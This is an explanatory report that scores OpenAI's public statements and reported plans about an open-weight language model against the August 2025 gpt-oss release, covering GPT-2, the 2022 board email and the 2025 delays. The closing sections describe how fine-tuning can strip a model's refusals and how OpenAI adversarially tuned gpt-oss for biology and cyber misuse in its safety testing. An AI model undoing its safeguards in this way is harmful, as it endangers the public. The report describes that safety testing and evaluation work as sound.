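# OpenAI's promises of open-weight models compared with actual release dates, 2023–2025

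## What OpenAI had released openly before, and how its statements are scored

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company that makes ChatGPT, published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models that anyone can download and run. People had been expecting such a model for more than two years, and a press report in May 2023 had described one in preparation. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that one was coming, and the company then postponed it twice. How well the statements match the events depends partly on what counts as an open model and what counts as a promise.

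### Weights, open-weight models and open-source models

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that the training process adjusts until the predictions are good. Engineers also call these numbers parameters and describe a model's size by how many it has. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and modify it with further training, known as fine-tuning. Everyone else has to send requests to the developer's computers, which is how people use ChatGPT.

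Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and training code may stay private. The gpt-oss models are open-weight. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so someone with a good laptop could use it to rewrite a private letter without an internet connection. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* gives a similar example of a person writing software offline.

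"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, has published a definition for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, all the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A blogger could then check the list of public sources to see whether the model had learned from her blog, and somebody with enough computing power could retrain it without the blog, neither of which is possible with the weights alone.

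Critics think even this definition is too weak. Schneier on Security argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets the data stay secret makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records, and that requiring all training data to be shared would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. This dispute doesn't affect gpt-oss, because OpenAI released neither the training data nor the training code.

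Everyday usage is much looser. In the Reuters story *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, Singh (2025) wrote that open-source models come with their complete code and training data, which is more than the Initiative requires. Engadget drew the distinction carefully but then gave two models from the French company Mistral as examples of open source. The Initiative's volunteers had tested another Mistral model, Mixtral, and it failed.

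In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers agreed on four labels for how open an AI model is, though they conceded that the meaning of the terms remains contested (G7, 2026). "Open Weights AI" covers models whose weights are free of charge and come with the code to run them, under a licence that doesn't restrict use. If the licence does restrict use, the label is "Weights Available AI". The two more open labels also require the training code, along with either the training data or a detailed account of it. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so the models count as "Open Weights AI". In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the analyst firm RedMonk sorted 40 models with downloadable weights and found that half were open-weight by the G7's definition, half were weights-available, and none was open-source.

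OpenAI and much of the press say "open source" when they mean open weights. A promise from OpenAI of an "open-source model" therefore counts as fulfilled once the company releases the weights.

### GPT-2: a release in four steps

OpenAI had hinted early that it would not publish everything. In a 2016 email, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI (quoted in Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). GPT-2 was the first prominent case of OpenAI holding something back.

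On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. Its text was fluent enough that OpenAI feared misuse, and the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed possible abuses including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

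MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted its plan to publish the rest in steps, which it called a "staged release," only later, in May.

| Date | Parameters in the released version | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

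Between the steps, OpenAI and outside partners studied how people might misuse the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so holding it back was becoming less useful. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious.

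In a later Cornell survey, people gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is fairly weak evidence of safety, since the company also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

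OpenAI released the final version of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, 264 days after announcing the model. The Next Web covered the release that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*. Researchers still disagree about staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that OpenAI's use of it started a debate and that some people continue to recommend it.

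In May OpenAI said it would share a fuller analysis "at the six month mark", which fell on 14 August. *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) came out on 20 August, six days late. There the company said it planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the half-size model changed its mind. It released the full model 77 days later.

### GPT-3 behind a service, CLIP and Whisper in the open

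OpenAI changed course with its next model, GPT-3, and never published the weights. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From 11 June 2020, OpenAI offered it through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), access started as a free two-month private test, with paid access to follow. In September, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020), while other customers kept using the API.

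OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing a service over open weights. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few people outside big companies could have used the weights. A company that runs its own model can also cut off customers who abuse it, whereas nobody can adjust access to an open model after release. Only the third reason is a safety argument, and it applies to open-weight models of any size.

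OpenAI continued to publish weights for other kinds of model. CLIP, from January 2021, matches pictures with text but does not write any. Given a photograph and the captions "a dog" and "a cat", it scores how well each caption fits. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model was trained to pick out the text that belonged to an image from 32,768 candidates. A few lines of code from OpenAI's *CLIP* repository are enough to download and run the model.

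Whisper followed on 21 September 2022. It transcribes recorded speech and can translate other languages into English. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio. In *Introducing Whisper* (2022), OpenAI said it was "open-sourcing" the system, but it listed only the models and the code for running them, so Whisper is open-weight in the stricter vocabulary.

### "The first open model since GPT-2"

When gpt-oss came out, many reports called it OpenAI's first open model since GPT-2. Jackson (2025) did so in the headline *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*. Goldman (2025) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company had released no open-weight model since GPT-2, which she dated to 2020. The date is wrong because GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the claim is wrong because OpenAI later released the weights of CLIP and Whisper.

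OpenAI's own wording was more careful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions Whisper and CLIP as models the company had already made openly available, and calls gpt-oss its first open-weight *language* models since GPT-2. With the word "language" added, the claim is almost true, with one obscure exception. In September 2020 OpenAI published *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), a code repository with instructions for running several trained models on any machine with an Nvidia graphics processor. These were GPT-style language models that researchers had fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Few people would call them a successor to GPT-2, but "first general-purpose open-weight language models since GPT-2" would be the exact phrase. On that reading, the gap was 2,100 days, from 5 November 2019 to 5 August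 2025.

### The scoring rule

This report records each statement about the coming model with its date, the speaker, the type of source, what the speaker promised and by when. The type of source matters most because it determines whether the statement counts as a promise.

A dated commitment is a public statement by OpenAI or its staff that the company will release a model by or within a stated time. Only dated commitments can count as kept or late. The deadline is the last day of the stated period, so a model promised "in June" is due by 30 June. A commitment is kept if the weights were available for download by the deadline and late if they came after it, with the delay counted from the deadline. If OpenAI postpones a release, the original deadline still applies. The announcement of the delay counts as a new statement and is scored separately if it names a new date.

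A public statement with no usable time limit is too vague to score, so the record gives only the number of days until the release. This is a little unfair to people who name a date, because those who don't can never be late, but inventing a deadline would be worse. OpenAI's August 2019 statement, "in a few months," would also have been too vague to score, though the company delivered in eleven weeks.

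Reported plans are listed separately. These are plans that the press attributed to OpenAI citing unnamed sources, or that appear in a private document. They can be compared with what happened, but they are not scored, because the source may have been mistaken or the company may have changed its mind, and in either case OpenAI had promised the public nothing. The plan reported in May 2023 is on this list.

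For scoring, "summer" ends on 22 September 2025, the autumn equinox. This is generous, since many people would say summer is over by the end of August, but the 5 August release falls within summer either way. "Coming months" has no firm limit, so it counts as too vague to score and gets only a count of the days to release.

All dates are San Francisco dates. A post made there in the evening is dated the next day in Europe and Asia, and republished news stories can also be dated a day later. For example, the Reuters story by Singh covers a post that Altman made on Monday 31 March 2025, but the web address of one copy contains the date 1 April. A one-day difference hardly matters over a span of months, but it could cause a kept deadline to be scored as missed.

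Here is the rule applied to two invented statements, both measured against the release on 5 August 2025.

| | "By the end of May" | "Soon" |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2025 | 10 January 2025 |
| Speaker | A named OpenAI researcher | A named OpenAI executive |
| Kind of source | Public post on X | Recorded interview |
| What the speaker promised | An open-weight language model | "Something open" |
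| By when | 31 May 2025 | No limit given |
| Mark | Late, by 66 days | Too vague to score; 207 days passed |

If the researcher had written "this summer", the same release would have kept the promise with 48 days to spare. The executive's remark gave no date and was also vague about what OpenAI would release. "Something open" could have meant a speech model like Whisper, or just a piece of code, so even with a deadline, people could have argued about whether OpenAI had met it.

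## The open model planned in 2022 and reported in 2023

On 1 October 2022, ten days after OpenAI released Whisper, Altman emailed the company's board about its open-source strategy. He wanted to create and release a language model "with the approximate capability of GPT-3" that people could run on their own hardware. The email became public in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted one paragraph of it in July 2026.

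Altman gave the board no date in that paragraph. He wrote twice that OpenAI would like to release the model "soon", the second time "soon, before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with freely downloadable weights, in August 2022.

He gave a competitive reason. He wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models", and he thought start-ups would then struggle to raise money. He didn't explain how, but if a model as good as GPT-3 is free, a start-up that asks investors to pay for training another one has little to sell, and a rival that gives one away gets less attention for it. Discouraging other releases could also pass for a safety argument, since fewer open models from other developers would mean fewer that nobody can control, but making it harder for start-ups to raise money could not.

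In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping GPT-3 behind an API: the model's size, lost sales and misuse. A model built for consumer hardware would have avoided the size problem. Altman did not mention the other two reasons in the quoted paragraph.

### What Sutskever and Murati thought of the idea

The lawsuit also revealed text messages from 2022. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) printed an exchange between Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever, who had argued in 2016 for becoming less open, worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". His message is ambiguous. If he thought a half-hearted release was pointless, he might have wanted a bigger one or none at all.

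Murati was keener. She thought OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a large and growing group of developers, and that spreading its technology widely would help it keep its lead and reduce competition. But OpenAI had heard that Stability was about to open-source a similar model, and she objected to rushing something out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" in response. She wrote that this was not in line with her motivations.

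Murati's objection is the closest the 2022 material comes to a timetable. If she meant the model in Altman's email, someone at OpenAI took "soon" to mean a matter of weeks. But Heath dates the texts only to 2022, so they may have come before or after the email, and Murati may have been objecting to rushing a different model.

Other messages from October 2022 suggest that Altman's remark about funding was serious and that OpenAI's leaders were trying to keep money from rivals in more than one way. Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor, had co-founded a rival company, Inflection, and OpenAI's leaders were discussing how to respond. According to Heath, Altman thought OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, planned to ask one prospective investor whether he would take part in a share sale on that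 condition.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, sixty days after the email, without releasing its weights. Competition from open models seems to have played a part in this launch too, and may have hastened it. Willison quotes a February 2023 Forbes article reporting that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products. It reversed that decision in November, after those products failed to catch on internally and tools like Stability AI's Stable Diffusion had set off a boom.

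OpenAI may also have had financial reasons not to give a model away. In a filing that Heath quotes, Musk's lawyers wrote that OpenAI began negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and that Microsoft wanted to see $100 million in revenue first. They also wrote that Microsoft had secured the right in 2021 to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during their agreement, except artificial general intelligence (AGI). A free model about as good as GPT-3 would have competed with GPT-3, which OpenAI was selling and Microsoft had licensed. This explanation for why the plan stalled is only a guess. Musk's lawyers had reason to stress the commercial pressure because they were arguing that OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission.

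A jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change of direction as a company, so the jury did not have to decide what became of one unreleased model.

### The May 2023 report

The public first heard of an open model from OpenAI on 15 May 2023, 226 days after the email, when The Information, a subscription technology news site, published "OpenAI Readies New Open-Source AI Model". The story linked the move to the growing number of open-source alternatives to ChatGPT. Other developers had already released open models by then, so OpenAI could no longer be first, if that had been Altman's aim.

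Most readers read the story in Reuters, whose reporter, Rajesh, attributed it to a single unnamed source, "a person with knowledge of the plan". OpenAI did not immediately respond to her request for comment. A longer version of the Reuters story, which TechCentral republished on 16 May, adds that OpenAI was unlikely to release a model that could compete with GPT. Neither version gives a release date.

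The May 2023 report that OpenAI was preparing an open model relied on a single anonymous source, which was weak support. The email makes the report more plausible because it shows that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted such a model in October 2022. The two descriptions are also compatible, since GPT-4 was already out by May 2023 and a model at the level of GPT-3 would not have rivalled OpenAI's best. But the email can't confirm that anyone was preparing a model seven months after it was written.

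### Humanloop's account and G3PO

Later that month Altman met a group of developers in London. Raza Habib, who ran Humanloop, a start-up that made tools for building on language models, attended and described the discussion on the company's blog. According to Habib, Altman said OpenAI was considering open-sourcing GPT-3. It had not done so partly because Altman doubted that many people or companies could host and run such a large model.

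The doubt about hosting GPT-3 was reasonable. At two bytes each, its 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, more than twenty times the memory that the smaller gpt-oss model needs. But that was no reason to hold back the model Altman had proposed in the email, a new one with similar abilities that would run on consumer hardware. Either the plan had changed by May 2023 or OpenAI was discussing two ideas.

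Fortune (2023) reported, also from Habib's account, that many developers were afraid to build on OpenAI's models in case OpenAI later launched competing products. Altman reportedly reassured them that ChatGPT would be OpenAI's only consumer product. Open weights would have protected them better, because a developer who has a copy of a model can keep using it whatever its maker does next.

Humanloop later took the post down at OpenAI's request. This doesn't confirm that Habib's account was true, since OpenAI might equally have objected to inaccuracies or to anyone publishing a private conversation. "Considering" is also much weaker than the "preparing to release" of two weeks earlier.

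In July 2023, the press reported that OpenAI was working on an open-source model codenamed G3PO. These reports gave no release date either. G3PO may well have been the model in The Information's May story, since the reports came so close together, but the codename alone does not establish that.

### Failure to deliver, or no promise to keep?

None of these four items is a public statement by OpenAI with a deadline, so under the scoring rule they are all reported plans and get no mark.

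| Date | Who described the plan | Model | By when | Days to 5 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2022 | Altman, in a private email | A new model about as capable as GPT-3, for consumer hardware | "Soon" | 1,039 |
| 15 May 2023 | One unnamed person, through The Information | A new open-source language model | No date | 813 |
| Late May 2023 | Altman, as retold by Habib | GPT-3 itself, under consideration | No date | About 800 |
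| July 2023 | Press reports | G3PO | No date | About 750 |

There is a fair case that OpenAI failed to deliver what its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted in 2022. He told the board that he wanted to release a model soon and ahead of competitors. The gpt-oss models arrived two years and ten months later, long after other developers had released open models of their own.

On this evidence, OpenAI missed a goal but did not break a promise in 2023. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "like to" do this, and he expected to discuss open-source strategy further at the next board meeting, so the paragraph doesn't show that the company had made a decision. Outsiders could not have relied on an email they had never seen. Developers who began waiting for an open model in May 2023 were relying on a news story based on an anonymous source, and OpenAI had not confirmed it to Reuters when the story ran.

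However, this report's evidence includes no OpenAI statements about open language models from August 2023 to December 2024. A public promise from those seventeen months would change the verdict for that period. It is also unclear whether anyone at the company explained what had happened to the plan.

No available evidence connects gpt-oss to G3PO or to the model in the email. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop, much as Altman had wanted, but so would almost any small open-weight model. The gpt-oss models are also reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering, and OpenAI did not yet offer such models in 2022. According to Willison, Altman said in early 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source and was still discussing whether to release weights. That sounds more like a new project than one nearing completion.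 The 1,039 and 813 days therefore measure how long people waited for an open language model, not how long OpenAI spent building gpt-oss.

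## From "we are discussing" to a missed June target, January to June 2025

Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark on 31 January 2025 in a Reddit AMA ("ask me anything"), where members of the public questioned OpenAI's leaders. When someone asked about releasing model weights, Altman replied, "Yes, we are discussing," in an answer that Willison (2025) reproduced. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that it was "not our current highest priority".

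Altman's "yes" confirmed only that people at OpenAI were discussing it. He presented his view of history as personal, and his description of the company's position was discouraging. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in the same session that the company might open some of its older models. That would have been a smaller step than building a new model, and he gave no date either.

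### The February poll

Less than three weeks later, Altman wrote as if OpenAI had already decided. He asked his followers on X which of two models would be more useful "for our next open source project". The first was a model at the level of o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI already offered. It would be "pretty small" but would still need GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI models. The second was "the best phone-sized model we can do", which would have to be much smaller and so probably less capable.

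The AI news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025) that the o3-mini option was ahead with just over twelve hours of voting left. The site also thought this option would take little business from OpenAI, because the company was testing GPT-4.5 and preparing GPT-5, and customers who wanted the best model would still have to pay for it.

In January, Altman had said only that OpenAI was discussing whether to release weights. In the poll, he asked which open model to build, but he gave no date and the poll did not commit OpenAI to a release.

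### The announcement of 31 March

OpenAI made the plan official on Monday 31 March. In *Open model feedback*, a web page with a form for developers, it wrote that it was planning to release its first open language model since GPT-2 "in the coming months". Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, used the same phrase on X, and Willison (2025) quoted Lightcap the next day.

"Coming months" could mean two months or ten. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) told readers to expect the model "later this year". Silicon UK's *OpenAI To Release Open-Weight AI Model* reported that Steven Heidel, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had promised in a post a model "this year" that people could run on their own machines. His post is the earliest dated commitment among these statements, though it left OpenAI nine months to meet it.

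Altman said the model would be able to reason, and SiliconANGLE compared this ability to o3-mini's, so the plan resembled the option that had been leading the poll. Altman wrote that OpenAI still had "some decisions to make" and would hold events where developers could give feedback and later "play with early prototypes". Singh reported for Reuters that the first event would take place in San Francisco within a few weeks, followed by others in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The web form asked developers which open models they had used and what features they wanted. OpenAI announced the model before it had finished designing it, which helps explain why the company was vague about the release date.

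Altman was more definite about the licence. He wrote that OpenAI would not do "anything silly", such as barring companies whose service had more than 700 million monthly active users. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions* called this an obvious dig at Meta, whose licence for its Llama models contains that limit. Only a few companies have that many users, so the limit does not affect most developers, but it would still have disqualified the model from the G7's later "Open Weights" label. Altman did not name a licence, though, and his remark ruled out only limits of that kind.

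He also promised that OpenAI would evaluate the model before release under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing whether a model reaches dangerous levels of capability. He said it would do "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release" (Sneha Singh, *OpenAI Aims for Best-in-Class Status with New ‘Open’ AI Model*, 2025).

The extra work was needed because fine-tuning can undo a developer's precautions. Suppose OpenAI trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Someone who has the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. OpenAI could not revoke that person's access, as it can with an API customer. Testing an open model therefore includes checking how dangerous a hostile user could make it, as well as how it behaves as released.

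Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said the company was examining this risk with internal teams and outside experts, and that it would not release any model that might pose catastrophic risks. Taken literally, this meant that a bad enough test result would have stopped the release. The Decoder noted that former employees had recently criticised OpenAI's internal safety testing, so some readers may have doubted that the company would apply this commitment strictly.

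### Pressure from DeepSeek and Meta

Altman wrote that OpenAI had been thinking about an open-weight model for some time, but that "now it feels important to do". Most reporters attributed the change to DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that had released R1, a strong reasoning model with downloadable weights, in January. Silicon UK wrote that DeepSeek's success had put OpenAI's closed approach under pressure, and that Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba had also done well with their open models. Meta's Llama models had reportedly passed a billion downloads by March. Fortune (2025) also linked Altman's "wrong side of history" remark to DeepSeek's success.

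Altman's statements support this account. Early in the year he said that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". In April an interviewer at the TED conference asked him whether DeepSeek had shaken him, and he answered by talking about the coming open model. He said it would be "near the frontier", meaning close to the most capable models in existence, and better than any open-source model then available. Search Engine Journal also quoted him as saying that OpenAI had held its first community session the night before, so the developer events, at least, had started on schedule. He accepted that some people would use the model in ways that he and his audience might not like.

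Lightcap gave a different reason, customer demand. He wrote that OpenAI had learned from start-ups and developers that some of them needed to fine-tune a model for a special task, control how quickly it responded, run it on their own premises or keep full control of their data. For example, a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company could run an open-weight model on its own servers. These are real advantages, but companies had wanted to control their data long before January 2025, so customer demand better explains why OpenAI might release an open model than why it made that decision in early 2025.

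Rao, an AI specialist, told Fortune (2025) that he did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek's releases, though they had shown that Chinese start-ups were no longer behind. He thought OpenAI would lose "influence, goodwill, and community innovation" if it ignored open-source developers. His explanation still involves competition, but for the loyalty of developers in general, with DeepSeek as only one of the rivals.

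Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously given as one reason for not releasing open models that Chinese firms would try to use its technology to improve their own. That argument weakened once DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was giving away a strong reasoning model. OpenAI would protect much less by withholding a similar one, and developers who wanted open weights would build on DeepSeek's model in the meantime.

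### The April report from unnamed sources

In late April the technology news site TechCrunch reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI was aiming to release the model in early summer. *OpenAI’s first open model in five years is coming* (Gülen, 2025) summarised the report and stated that OpenAI was training a new model from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. The company expected it to beat DeepSeek's R1 on certain benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) but to fall short of o3, OpenAI's own larger reasoning model.

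Sneha Singh added that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, was leading the work. The model would take in and produce text, run on high-end consumer hardware and have a highly permissive licence. Developers might be able to switch its reasoning on and off to save time on easy questions. If the release went well, OpenAI might release others, including smaller models.

The most unusual idea was a feature that Altman called a "handoff" at a meeting with developers, one of whom had suggested it. The open model would send questions that were too hard for it to OpenAI's larger models over the internet. For example, a model on someone's laptop could tidy up a paragraph alone but pass on a request to check a long contract. Gülen pointed out that this could bring OpenAI extra revenue and draw open-source developers towards its paid services. It would also have worked against a benefit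 Lightcap had advertised, because customers who needed full control of their data could not let the model send it to OpenAI. The company had not set a price and was not certain to build the feature.

TechCrunch's sources seem to have been well informed, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a text-only model family with a permissive licence and adjustable reasoning effort. The "early summer" target came from anonymous sources, so it counts as a reported plan, like the one in May 2023, rather than a promise. It was also ambitious, because the model was reportedly still at an early stage in late April, about two months before the end of June.

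### Altman gives senators a date

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the US Senate's commerce committee, and this time he gave a date. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina was worried that developers, particularly in poorer countries, would build their applications on Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's. He asked how important it was for the United States to lead in open and closed models.

Altman thought it was important to lead in both. According to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he went on to say "we are going to release an open source model" and that OpenAI believed it "will be the leading model this summer". This implies a release by summer. Although "this summer" could describe the model's ranking rather than its release date, the model would have to be out by then to lead.

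Altman gave the reason in the same answer, saying that OpenAI wanted people "to build on the U.S. stack". He later told another senator that the stack runs from chips at the bottom to applications at the top, and that he wanted the whole world to use the American one. An open model helps because developers who might otherwise choose a free Chinese model can choose a free American one. Altman used rivalry with China to argue for openness, the reverse of OpenAI's earlier argument.

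This was much firmer than "in the coming months". Altman said "we are going to", named a season, and was speaking on the record to a committee of Congress. But he seems to have given the date only because of Budd's question. His prepared statement had just one sentence on the subject, "We want to open source very capable models", with no date. He did give a year for other products in the same document, writing that in 2025 OpenAI would release tools for sophisticated software engineering and AI agents that could make doctor's appointments.

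### "Later this summer but not June"

On 10 June, 33 days after the hearing, Altman postponed the model. He wrote on X that people should "expect it later this summer but not june" because the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing" that would be "very very worth the wait" but needed a bit longer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) reproduced the post and suggested that the delay might be good news.

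Altman did not describe the result. It could have been a better way of training the model or a new ability, so nobody outside OpenAI could judge whether it justified a delay. The reason he gave in June was that the research had gone well, and he did not mention safety. In March, OpenAI had promised extra safety tests, which could easily have taken longer than planned.

The delay did not break any of the dated commitments below. Under the scoring rule, "this summer" had more than three months left, and "this year" had more than six.

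| Date in 2025 | Speaker | What was to come | By when | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Altman, on Reddit | Nothing definite | No date | Too vague to score; 186 days passed |
| About 18 February | Altman, in a poll on X | An open model, size undecided | No date | Too vague to score; about 168 days passed |
| 31 March | Altman on X, and OpenAI's website | An open-weight language model | "In the coming months" | Too vague to score; 127 days passed |
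| About 31 March | Heidel, in a public post | A model for people's own hardware | "This year" | Kept, with 148 days to spare |
| April | Altman, at TED | An open model near the frontier | No date | Too vague to score; about four months passed |
| Late April | Unnamed sources, through TechCrunch | An open reasoning model | Early summer | Reported plan, so no mark |
| 8 May | Altman, in the Senate | A leading open-source model | "This summer" | Kept, with 48 days to spare |
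| 10 June | Altman, on X | The open-weight model | "Later this summer" | Kept, with 48 days to spare |

June gets no mark because the evidence for a June target comes from press reports and from the post in which Altman cancelled it. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that OpenAI had originally planned to release the model before the end of the month, but the article appeared after Altman's post and may have relied on it. TechCrunch's "early summer" could have included July. Altman would hardly have written "but not june" unless he knew people were expecting the model then, so OpenAI very probably had a June target. It released the model 36 days after the end of June.

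## The July 2025 postponement for safety tests and the August release

On 9 July, four weeks after Altman ruled out a June release, Warren (2025) reported in The Verge article *OpenAI’s open language model is imminent* that the model could appear "as soon as next week". His unnamed sources called it similar to o3-mini and said that Microsoft's Azure, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and other large cloud providers would offer it. OpenAI did not comment before publication. Warren expected a July release but warned that OpenAI often changes its dates because of development problems, server shortages, rivals' announcements or leaks.

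### Altman's post of 11 July

Two days later, on Friday 11 July, Altman confirmed the plan and cancelled it in the same post on X. OpenAI had "planned to launch our open-weight model next week", he wrote, but it needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He added that "we are not yet sure how long it will take us". Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* reproduced the whole post, which ended with an apology for the bad news. (Copies dated 12 July use a later time zone.)

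The planned release week ran from Monday 14 to Friday 18 July. OpenAI had never publicly promised a release that week. The plan was known only from Warren's sources and then from the post that postponed the release, so, like the June target, it counts as a reported plan and gets no mark. Altman did not withdraw his June statement that the model would come "later this summer", so the deadline remained 22 September.

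OpenAI does not seem to have named another date before the release. Gizmodo (2025) noted that there was no new timeline and said the launch could slip towards autumn if OpenAI had to retrain the model. Gamblers were more optimistic, with the betting site Polymarket putting the chance of a release before September at 81%, according to a Hacker News comment on 12 July. It is unclear whether anyone reported a new target from unnamed sources in late July, but that would be another reported plan and would not change any of the marks.

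### Why OpenAI could not take the weights back

Altman explained the delay by saying that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". If OpenAI discovers a week after launch that ChatGPT gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question, it can change the model on its own computers, and every user gets the corrected version. If it finds the same fault in an open-weight model, it can take down the files and publish a better version, but anyone who already downloaded the original still has a working copy and can pass it on.

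Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, made the same point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he called the model "phenomenal" but wrote that "This one can't be deprecated". Deprecating a model means retiring it, usually in favour of a newer one.

OpenAI can act fully on a bad test result only before it releases an open-weight model, which is a good reason to test thoroughly. But this was just as true in March, when OpenAI promised extra tests for the same reason, so it doesn't explain why the company found that it needed more tests a few days before the launch.

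### What the safety tests found

OpenAI published the test results alongside the models on 5 August. It had adapted versions of gpt-oss-120b for misuse in biology and in cybersecurity, to see how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the model. OpenAI tested whether either version would reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, and has not released them. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

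*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, compared the adapted models with o3, which the company had already judged to be below "High". The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. The cybersecurity version scored below o3 on every test. The table gives the main results from the model card, which covers both the release version of gpt-oss-120b and the adapted versions.

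| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | Median expert: 42% | Every model scored lower |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | A strong expert: 36.4% | Every model scored lower |
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | A strong expert: 63% | Every model scored higher |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average human: 40% | Every model scored higher |
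| Professional-level hacking puzzles | o3 | The adapted model scored 3 points lower |
| Attacks on a simulated computer network | No human score | No model succeeded unaided |

(A "strong expert" is one at the 80th percentile, who scores better than about four-fifths of the experts tested.)

The models answered biology questions well but were poor at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither adapted version reached "High".

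Three outside parties reviewed the methods: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the twelve the reviewers had marked as most urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth (METR, 2025).

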